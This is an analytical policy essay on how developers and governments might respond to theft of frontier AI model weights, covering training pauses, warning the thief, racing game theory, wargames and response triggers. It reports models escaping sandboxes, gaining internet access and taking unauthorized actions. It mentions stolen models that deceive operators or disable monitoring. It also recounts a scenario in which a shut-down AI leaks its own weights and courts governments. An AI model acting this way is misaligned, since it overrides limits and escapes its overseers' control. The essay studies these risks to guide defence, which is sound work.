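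Developers have shown that they can stop and restart training. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It did so because a research model had gained limited internet access, not because anyone had taken weights. During the pause, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had also paused frontier training in August, after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic paused some training and hacking tests after its own agents took unauthorized actions (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

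OpenAI evidently stayed competitive despite the pauses, since the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra two months after training resumed. But a pause of eleven days may be too short after a theft, because OpenAI knew that its own model was the problem, whereas a developer with an intruder has to find someone who is hiding. OpenAI's method of checking its repairs would still be useful. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment, which revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines and unexpected paths to the internet.

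In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer's next model were four months from release when a theft occurred, a six-week halt would extend the time that the stolen copy matched the developer's best released model from four months to almost five and a half.

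A developer can weigh that cost against the chance of a second theft. Suppose a six-week halt costs $2 billion in delayed revenue and idle chips, and losing the next model would cost $40 billion. The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing that model by more than 5 percentage points. A halt of only the first two weeks would cost about $670 million, so it would need to lower that chance by only about 1.7 points. Those weeks probably bring most of the benefit, because that is when the intruder is most likely to still have access. This favors starting a short halt immediately and extending it only if investigators still can't rule out access.

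Competition is a weaker reason to keep developing the next model than it was before the theft. If the thief can take that model too, finishing it sooner doesn't give the developer a lead over the thief. Finishing sooner could still matter in competition with other American companies, though the same intruder may be in their networks.

A sudden halt can also warn the intruder. Lotz reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Anthropic intends the pause to keep AI from improving itself too quickly, but a developer could also use a routine pause like this to search for intruders without revealing that it suspects one.

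### Whether to warn the thief

The developer may know that the stolen model sometimes deceives its operators, disables monitoring or breaks into other systems. The thief may not know this, especially if it stole a checkpoint from the middle of training. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training.

The case for warning the thief about the stolen model's dangerous behavior is that an accident in the thief's data center could hurt people in other countries, for example if an agent escaped onto the internet. If the developer explained what triggers the behavior, the thief could keep the model offline and arrange a reliable way to shut it down. For a model already on sale, the developer may have published much of this information.

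However, warning the thief about the model's faults would confirm that the victim knows about the theft, and perhaps reveal which checkpoint it thinks the thief has. It would also make the model more useful to the thief, because a state that understands a model's faults can trust it with more important work. Without the warning, the state might not give the model such work, which would benefit the victim as long as the state noticed the faults before they caused an accident.

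The thief might also not believe the warning. If a government had already claimed that the model had a backdoor, a true warning would look like another trick. Before anyone contacts the thief, officials therefore have to choose between making that claim and giving the warning.

The best test for whether to warn a state about flaws in a model it stole is whether they could harm people elsewhere. The developer needn't warn the state that the model writes bad code or gives poor military advice. It should press its own government to send a warning if the model might escape, attack outside systems or help cause an epidemic. The warning should describe the behavior and how to contain it, but not the training methods that would remove it.

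In the United States, the government should decide whether to send a warning and deliver it, since the developer may not know who the thief is or what else officials are doing. If the suspect is China, a hotline may be a suitable channel. Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set one up with China for reporting AI incidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The government could use it to send a message about a danger common to many frontier models without accusing China of theft.

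If the weights are public, nobody can contact every holder privately, so the developer should publish the warning. This matters because the people running leaked copies will include hobbyists and small companies that don't know how to contain the model. Criminals will also read the warning, so it should leave out any detail that would help someone provoke the behavior.

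## National AI strategy once a rival holds the weights

After a theft, the government has to reconsider its whole approach to AI. American policy relies on the country's lead in AI capability, measured in time, and a theft can erase most of that lead in a day. The right response depends largely on how fast the lead would return and whether the rival could steal again.

### How quickly the lead returns

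Suppose a rival eight months behind steals the leader's best model. The two countries then have equally good models. If the rival advances at half the leader's speed from then on, because it lacks chips or know-how, the leader will be three months ahead after six months. In general, the lead equals the months since the theft multiplied by one minus the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's.

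| Rival's speed compared with the leader's | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Time to regain an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 4.5 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 50 percent | 3 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| 75 percent | 1.5 months | 3 months | 32 months |
| 100 percent | None | None | Never |
| 125 percent | 1.5 months behind | 3 months behind | Never |

After the theft, the size of the original lead no longer matters, so a country that was twelve months ahead is in the same position as one that was four months ahead. The time the rival needs to get the model working also matters little, because at half speed a three-week delay adds only about ten days to the leader's lead.

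If the rival is clearly slower than the leader, the chance of another theft is the most important assumption. A rival working at half the leader's speed would be six months behind a year after the first theft, but stealing the newest model just before the end of that year would erase the whole lead. By comparison, slowing the rival to a quarter of the leader's speed would add three months to the lead. A rival that stole the newest model every six months would never be more than three months behind. If the rival is nearly as fast as the leader, the leader has little lead to lose, and the rival's speed matters most.

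Half speed is a guess, and it probably wouldn't last. A rival that had stayed eight months behind for some time was advancing as fast as the leader, partly because following is easier than leading, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes, drawing on earlier work. After the theft, the rival has less to copy and slows down, but it speeds up again as the gap reopens. If its speed rises steadily from half the leader's at parity to match the leader's at an eight-month gap, the lead is 2.5 months after six months, 4.2 after a year and 6.2 after two years. The simple formula gives twelve months after two years, more than the lead before the theft, so it is best used only for the first year.

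The thief may also have taken research secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that coming algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than having ten or even a hundred times as many chips. If he is right, a rival with the leader's research notes might hardly slow down. Officials would have to estimate its speed from little evidence, and even now, estimates of how much time Klaus Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet bomb program differ fourfold.

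### The theft in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, follows a theft and its consequences month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its research on algorithms, and it keeps the model for internal use. China's hackers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders must therefore choose between stealing a model now and waiting for a better one.

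In the scenario AI 2027, China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2, a model built by the American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. Hackers use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. An AI agent monitoring network traffic detects the theft, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI compute to a hardened site without outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

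By August, DeepCent is using the stolen model but advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. It is two months behind, slightly closer than the formula predicts, possibly because a spy was still passing research secrets to Beijing. By June, AI had made OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times faster, so a two-month lead at that rate equals about 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

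The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it can't show what a real theft would lead to. But some of its steps can already be compared with what has happened.

| Step in the scenario | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading company's security is about SL3 | Supported: reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| A powerful model stays inside the company and speeds up its work | Supported: Anthropic has used its unreleased Model 2 heavily |
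| China is about six months behind | Roughly supported: open models, many of them Chinese, were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025, and the gap later narrowed |
| One American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | Contradicted: the leading companies are much closer |
| China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | Not supported: American agencies were still accusing six separate companies in September |
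| China steals the weights, and an AI monitor notices at once | No publicly confirmed case |
| American cyberattacks fail to stop the thief's project | No comparable case |

The fourth row comes from AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's creators that puts the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. Such a small gap makes theft harder to prevent, because a thief that can't get into the leading company can steal from another and end up at most two months behind the frontier. The review also found that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measurable indicators, so the scenario's dates were probably too early.

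Security professionals polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, according to *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most of their colleagues. Dean also expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month, a more cautious estimate than the scenario's, in which the company's leaders tell the White House after an early-morning alert.

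### Speeding up

Supporters of racing want their country to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present the case for it fairly. That case assumes that AGI is possible soon, that it would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else (a decisive strategic advantage), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or will race. Some supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower AI development would slow safety research.

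A theft makes the case for faster development feel more urgent. The leader has lost its safety margin, and if it has more chips than the rival, speeding up is the obvious way to use them. But the theft is weaker evidence that the rival is racing than it seems, since an intelligence service may want the model only for hacking.

The assumption about decisive advantage is the most doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate others, and that rivals can prevent this by stealing weights or sabotaging the leader. A large gap could still open if the leader's security became good enough to stop other states, or if AI began improving itself very rapidly, though they argue that such rapid improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

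### Does expected theft remove the benefit of racing?

If a rival will steal each new model, racing seems pointless because the leader pays for advances that both countries get. The usual reply is that the rival would make the same advances anyway. Researchers can test both claims with a game-theory model.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c.

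Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 15. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20, which exceeds the cost of 15, so both countries race even though both would do better if neither did.

Theft reduces the gain from accelerating. Suppose the rival steals AGI whenever the leader gets it first, and each country then receives 60. Being first is now worth only 40 more to the leader than being second, so the gain from accelerating falls to 0.25 × 40 = 10, less than the cost. The rival's gain also falls to 10, since it can get 60 by waiting and stealing. In this example, racing stops being the better choice in all cases once the chance of theft exceeds 50 percent.

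Expected theft therefore weakens the case for racing but doesn't remove it. The leader would still rather build AGI and have the rival steal it than let the rival have AGI alone, because the leader can't count on stealing the rival's model. Under these assumptions, if the leader is certain that the rival will accelerate, it should accelerate too, since it will face the catastrophic risk either way.

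This result assumes that one country's racing creates all of the risk, which Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. If a second racer adds another 15 to the harm, the leader's gain from joining the race, before subtracting that 15, is 20 when theft is impossible but only 10 when theft is certain. The leader should therefore hold back when theft is certain, even if the rival races, because the added harm exceeds the gain.

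Even if a rival would eventually make the same advance anyway, theft could give it the advance sooner. Suppose an advance takes the leader 12 months and would take the rival, working at half the speed, 24 months alone. If the rival steals it as soon as the leader develops it, the rival has it a year early. If the rival had to develop it alone, defenders could use that year to repair software and prepare for the new capability.

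Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position with payoffs that show only a ranking, not measured values.

| What one country does | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Races, after their corrections | 3 | 1 |

They lower one payoff because a race increases catastrophic risk, and the other because theft and sabotage make a decisive advantage less likely. With these corrections, racing now beats holding back only if the other country also races. They don't say what to do against a rival that is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. A country that has just suffered a theft will find that harder to believe, but its reaction can still convince the rival that a race has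 begun.

### Slowing down until the next model is secure

In the model of the lead, the best argument for slowing down is that a second theft could erase all of the lead regained since the first. But Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would take about twelve months to raise weight security from SL3 to SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. If the leader stopped development for that year, a rival progressing at half the leader's usual speed would end it six months ahead.

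A partial slowdown is more realistic. At three-quarters of its usual speed, the leader would be three months ahead after a year instead of six. If this lowers the chance of a theft at the end of the year from 70 percent to 10 percent, the expected lead rises from 1.8 months to 2.7. But if the chance of theft at full speed was only 40 percent, slowing down reduces the expected lead from 3.6 months to 2.7. Whether to slow down therefore depends on how likely another theft is and how much the delay improves security, so engineers should have to show which protections the extra time would make possible.

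Slower development also helps with safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before the next replaces it. Even if safety research needs the newest models, as some claim, researchers also need time to work with them. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if a developer can't stop when a model fails them.

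### Government control

Government control can mean anything from placing security staff inside companies to nationalization. The strongest argument for more control is security. Most of the professionals in Dean's polls thought companies would need government help to reach SL5. A government could also require every leading developer to meet the same standard, so that a thief couldn't just target the least protected one.

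Officials could also pool computing power. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to seize smaller companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. In the model of the lead, more compute would speed up the leader relative to the rival. But a combined project would also let a thief steal everyone's best work from one place.

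The scenario illustrates, but does not prove, other drawbacks of government control. Its president at first rejects nationalization because advisers say it would destroy the industry's success. New clearance rules later push out some foreign employees and people sympathetic to AI safety, yet one spy remains. Control would also give a few officials more power, and a rival might take it as a sign that the country is preparing for conflict.

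The essay *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* challenges the case for a single national project, arguing that powerful AI has spread through open models and falling prices, so concentrating computing power brings less geopolitical advantage than Aschenbrenner expected. That argument is much stronger for capabilities anyone can already download than for an unreleased model like the one in the scenario. After a theft, a government should probably take charge of protecting such models well before it considers taking over the research.

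### Negotiating limits

Each country could agree to limit its most dangerous development if the other does the same. RAND researchers disagree about how easily such cooperation could emerge. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a competition in which the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but their incentives lead them to sabotage each other. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

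In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repeated choices can help sustain restraint. Each round, the countries earn points from ordinary AI progress, and AGI may arrive. With the numbers used above and no theft, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint holds when normal development earns at least 0.6 points a year more than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 5 points. Negotiations are therefore more promising while AGI still seems distant. Accelerating may well earn more than normal development, in which case an agreement would also need penalties.

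These results are based on assumptions rather than observations of governments. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical and assume that they agree about the risks, which is especially doubtful after one has stolen the other's model weights. Both models are more useful for identifying what an agreement would require than for predicting whether countries will sign it.

Any limit on large training runs would need verification, because a country won't hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rival is doing so. A theft destroys trust, but inspectors could check compliance without settling who stole what. The limit would apply to future models, so it is separate from asking the thief to guard its copy.

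The two sides would also disagree about when to freeze development. The rival would be glad to freeze on the day of the theft, when their models are equal, while the leader would rather wait six months and freeze with a three-month lead. An immediate freeze rewards the thief, but waiting gives it time to steal again. The two sides might compromise by limiting the most dangerous kinds of training while ordinary development continues.

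### A strategy that doesn't depend on the lead

All these options are easier with a secure lead. The Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller at RAND, is meant to work whoever is ahead. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, build defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term choices open as possible. It would not try to win the race to AGI or restrict how fast anyone develops it.

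Frelinger and Mueller think a race becomes especially dangerous when governments believe the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The victim of a theft can start on it without knowing how fast the thief will advance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI.

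Rideout, like Mazarr's proposal for mutual restraint, looks stronger if AI's advantages arrive gradually than if one breakthrough gives a country weapons that nobody can resist. Since nobody knows which will happen, investing in resilience also makes sense alongside every other option, except to the extent that it diverts money and engineers from them.

### The rival's position

A government that steals weights may see the theft as self-defense. In *AI 2027*, American companies control 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China 10 percent, and Chinese leaders fear that small differences in AI capability will become large differences in military capability. To them, the theft only reduces a threat, and American retaliation proves the threat was real.

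The thieves remain insecure even with the stolen model. They still have to train its successor with fewer chips, and they expect the victim to improve its security and attack their data centers. Dean predicts that China would lock down its own research after the theft because it would then have something worth stealing. Other countries would then learn less about Chinese AI, and American analysts would find it harder to judge how fast China was advancing.

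By August 2027 in the scenario, China is falling behind again. Some of its officials want to try another theft, while others want action against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. If the victim of a theft refuses all talks, the rival's officials who favor talks will have few results to point to. But the rival may be using talks to gain time, so the victim should test the offer by asking for inspections early.

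### Allies without a frontier model

An allied country can suffer from a theft without having any say in how the developer protected the weights. Its ministries and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, but it has no comparable model to find the flaws in that software. It needs an early warning and access to the developer's model, and it may get neither if Washington keeps the theft secret.

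*AI 2027* shows how allies could be denied access to frontier models. In its scenario, OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it doesn't count internal use as deployment, so the British never see Agent-2. The real institute has had better access and has tested OpenAI's strongest models without their safeguards. But the June 2026 licensing order, which led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone, showed how suddenly American policy can cut off foreign users. Allies should ask now for agreements that cover internally used models and guarantee access for defensive work after a theft.

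Some allies have bargaining power. The United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to help restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and both could ask for model access in return. They might also press for negotiations sooner than Washington would, since a race would expose them to its dangers without giving them control over the result.

Countries that feel excluded may turn to the stolen model. In AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variant of *AI 2027*, an AI that the United States has shut down leaks its own weights and offers its help to dozens of governments. They are tempted because they have no good alternative and fear becoming permanent clients of the United States. The story involves far more capable AI than today's, but a thief could make a similar offer with an ordinary stolen model. Allies would find it much easier to refuse if they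 already had reliable access to the original.

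## Rehearsing the plan and ordering the responses

Different people control the responses described so far, and they can easily undermine one another's work. A Treasury official drafting sanctions may not know that a public accusation would expose the only spy inside the thief's AI project. Exercises in which officials talk through an invented crisis are an inexpensive way to find such conflicts before a theft. Most published exercises concern related crises, such as cyberattacks that use AI, so their findings apply to weight theft only by analogy.

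### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND has used its "Day After" exercise format for decades. Its researchers applied it to nuclear proliferation before running an information warfare exercise six times in early 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The current series is about AGI. By October 2025, the team had run nine scenarios 52 times in total, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. That is about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

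*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

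In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because a government can hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it, players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

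A weight theft could create the same dilemma. The United States would want to pressure Beijing if China stole the model, but it might need help from the Chinese police if a criminal stole it and was looking for a buyer. If the United States accused China early, it could lose that help.

Other scenarios in the series are relevant to the choice of response. In Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times and reported on in March 2026, players favored acquiring or disrupting a rival's model, though acquiring one in secret would itself be weight theft. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, involving 119 participants. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors, but after a weight theft, restricting the developer's model would not affect the stolen copy.

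### Officials in Europe and members of Congress

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, and the government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

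That second turn is close to a public leak of stolen weights. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which may have been biased. They found specific advice to the most exposed organizations more useful than broad warnings or silence, which supports contacting a thief's likely targets directly.

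On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the AI agent that played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, China quarantines Taiwan in summer 2027 and tries to delay American forces by attacking transport networks. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, freight rail and logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

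Over three moves, Red Kraken first attacked West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption, then shifted toward logistics software that the Americans had left undefended. CSIS concluded that each defensive choice revealed the defenders' priorities.

The rules explain part of this result. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts six on each of five targets. An attacker who sees this can win the five empty targets with 15 tokens. An attacker who has to guess, and puts six tokens on each of five random targets, wins 2.5 on average. Red Kraken had the advantage of seeing the American moves before responding. A thief would have some of that advantage in a patching surge, because it could watch which programs received urgent fixes and attack the others. Software makers can reduce this advantage by including the fixes in their ordinary updates where that delays the fixes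 by only a day or two.

Outsiders know little about how the lawmakers reasoned because reporters had to leave before play began, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). CSIS cites the exercise to support several bills and more funding for similar games.

### What role-play can predict

Exercises are a good way to find gaps in a plan, and a single run may be enough. If none of the participants knows who can order a software company to act, the plan has a gap, however artificial the scenario is.

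Exercises are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance. But four out of four would still happen about 5 percent of the time if only 47 percent of such groups would ask for one. Ten out of ten would be about as likely if 74 percent would ask. Running the exercise more times wouldn't correct for a misleading scenario, since every group receives the same one.

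An exercise's results also depend on who plays. Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former officials among the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency; the rest were analysts. One run had a single official among its 12 players. In six runs of another scenario, a Chinese crash program to build AGI, players' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. An exercise on the same theft could therefore produce different recommendations after a change of administration.

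Players in a two-hour game also don't risk their careers or a war. Girven says the series aims for preparedness rather than prediction, and the method can support little more than that.

### Responses that get in each other's way

Most conflicts between responses arise because one step reveals a secret or uses up a threat that another step needs.

| Response | What it can spoil | How to reduce the conflict |
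|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | The intelligence source behind it; private talks on guarding the copy | Contact the thief privately first, and publish only traces from the developer's own network |
| Patching surge | Secrecy about the discovery; spying that depends on the flaws | Send many reports in normal times, and briefly hold back only flaws used to watch the thief |
| Sabotage | Talks on custody; access to the thief's network | Try talks first, and keep a second way in |
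| General release | Limits on who can use the model | Wait until the copy leaks or the most urgent fixes are in place |
| Full sanctions | The threat of sanctions | Impose some and hold back the rest |
| Disclosure to investors | A secret investigation | Have the request for a legal delay ready |

The government should usually let patching go ahead even if it alerts the thief that someone has noticed, because the thief could be making reliable attacks within days. A public accusation can wait, since the thief has the copy either way. If officials are 84 percent sure of the culprit and expect a source in the thief's network to make them 98 percent sure within a month, waiting would lower the chance of accusing the wrong country from 16 percent to 2 percent.

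Sabotage and talks are harder to combine, because a state that has just lost a data center has little reason to believe that the attacker wants only to keep the weights away from criminals. The drawback of general release is that criminals will still know about the software flaws they found with the model, even if the developer later withdraws it.

Political pressure may push leaders to respond in the wrong order. In cyber wargames described by The Republic of Agora (2025), participants disagreed about whether the American public needed to see sharp retaliation. One argued that a covert response would reassure nobody, because "Nobody's gonna know about it." Leaders who share that view would probably accuse someone too early. They could instead announce protective steps, such as emergency help for hospitals, without naming a culprit.

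### A decision table for one theft

Suppose a developer learns that an intruder may have copied an unreleased model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Investigators estimate a 70 percent chance that the thief has a usable copy. The actions in bold are worth taking whoever the thief is. The other rows show what to add.

| Thief and confidence | First day | First week | First month | First year |
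|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including an unknown thief | **Save logs and memory; stop any transfer still under way; alert the government** | **Start the patching surge; test the stolen version; move other models out of reach** | **Update the damage assessment; look for signs of the model in use** | **Raise weight security; replace systems that nobody can patch** |
| A state, 60 to 90 percent sure | Nothing more | Protect its likely targets; send a private message about guarding powerful models | Draft sanctions; look for evidence that a forger couldn't fake | Confirm the finding or drop it |
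| A state, over 95 percent sure | Tell a few allies | Ask for custody of the copy, with sanctions as the threat | Accuse it publicly if talks fail; impose some sanctions | Tighten chip controls; negotiate limits on future models |
| A criminal or insider, copy not yet public | Arrest suspects within reach; freeze accounts | Ask other governments, including rivals, to help find buyers | Bring charges; sanction brokers | Prosecute |
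| Anyone, weights public | Publish a safety warning; ask hosts to remove the files | Give access to any defender who passes an identity check | Consider general release with safeguards | Plan for everyone having the capability |

If a state's copy leaks, responders should move to the bottom row at once, even if they are still unsure who the thief was. A state and a criminal may both be involved, as when a contractor steals the weights and later sells them to a state. In that case, the government can pursue the contractor without yet accusing the state.

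The confidence levels come from comparing the good an action does when it targets the right culprit with the harm it does when it targets the wrong one. If a mistaken action does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, officials should be at least 75 percent sure of the culprit before acting, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. A private message sent to the wrong country might do only a quarter as much harm as a correctly sent one does good, so 20 percent would be enough. For sabotage, the ratio of harm to good might be 19 to 1, which requires 95 percent. These ratios are invented, but officials could agree on their own before a theft.

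Sabotage does not appear in the table because officials couldn't reach 95 percent confidence on this evidence. Even if they were 98 percent sure which state was responsible, the chance that that state had a usable copy would be only about 69 percent (0.98 × 0.70), and better attribution can't raise that figure above 70 percent.

### Triggers and the power to act

The bold actions will start on time only if someone has decided in advance what triggers them. Choosing triggers is hard because a major cyber incident can look routine in its early stages, as RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* notes. A useful trigger is one that a duty officer can check at night.

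| Trigger | What starts | Who can call it off |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplained transfer as large as a compressed copy of the weights, or a credible tip | Saving evidence, cutting the connection and calling the government | The developer's head of security |
| A 20 percent chance that someone has a usable copy | The patching surge and a short halt to training | One named White House official, with the developer |
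| The model turns up in an attack or online | Warnings to targets and wider access for defenders | The same official |

Starting a surge whenever theft is 20 percent likely would mean about four false alarms for every real theft. If the first two weeks of a surge cost $50 million, those four false alarms would cost $200 million. Only part of that money would be wasted, because the software would be safer even after a false alarm.

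A loss of confidentiality should be enough by itself to trigger a response plan. In June 2024 CISA held the first federal exercise on AI security incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia (Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024)). The exercise's definition of an incident, as quoted by SecurityWeek, covered threats to an AI system's confidentiality only if they were serious enough to disrupt the system's behavior. That definition could miss a weight theft, because copying the weights doesn't disrupt the system.

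The plan should also specify what automated defenses may do without human approval. After an Army exercise, Lieutenant General Eubank said the biggest lesson for the Army's cyber command was that it needed to determine how much risk to accept from AI agents, according to Breaking Defense. A developer could let an agent cut off a suspicious transfer of weights, since a mistake would do little harm. It shouldn't let an agent enter outside networks or shut down the whole service on its own.

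Much of the remaining preparation is paperwork, such as the draft sanctions order, the emergency patching directive and the source-code contracts. Each document needs a named signatory and a deputy. Each emergency power should expire after a few weeks unless someone renews it, because measures meant for the first week could otherwise stay in force long after the stolen model is out of date.

Someone also has to speak to the rival government. In May 2026, alarm over Mythos led American officials to explore reviving talks with China about an emergency channel for AI, according to The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). After that month's summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)).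 China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Such a protocol would suit a custody request that doesn't mention the theft. But trade negotiators are now the main coordinators of AI issues between the two countries, according to Reuters reporting cited by Fudan University. It helps that they meet often, but they might bargain over the request as they do over tariffs or chips. A separate pair of duty officers, with authority to pass urgent messages straight to national leaders, would be safer. Semafor reports that even supporters of a channel are wary of trusting China, so the American side should decide in advance which facts about a theft it will never send.

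### American proposals and China's four phases

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, the most relevant American proposal, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine three scenarios, including a foreign state's theft of a powerful model's weights. They recommend hotlines with trained staff, government auditors inside AI companies, a dedicated emergency unit, plans with clear triggers, and regular drills. For a model that escapes control, they set out steps for the first 48 hours. For stolen weights, they say the government would have few options afterwards and most preparation should go into prevention. They are right that nobody can recall the weights, but patching and access for defenders can still limit the harm.

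*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) comes closer to a response plan. It gives policymakers questions for choosing among actions in seven areas, including diplomacy, finance, law enforcement and the military. The paper covers AI that can carry out cyberattacks, regardless of who built it, so much of the paper applies to a stolen model.

China's Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases, which the government has used for natural disasters and epidemics. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) suggests measures for each phase.

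| China's phase | Measures suggested by Zhang and colleagues | Closest measures in Wasil and colleagues | What a weight theft also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards that increase with a model's dangerous abilities; channels to the authorities | Auditors, protection of weights, response plans and drills | Signed contracts and draft orders |
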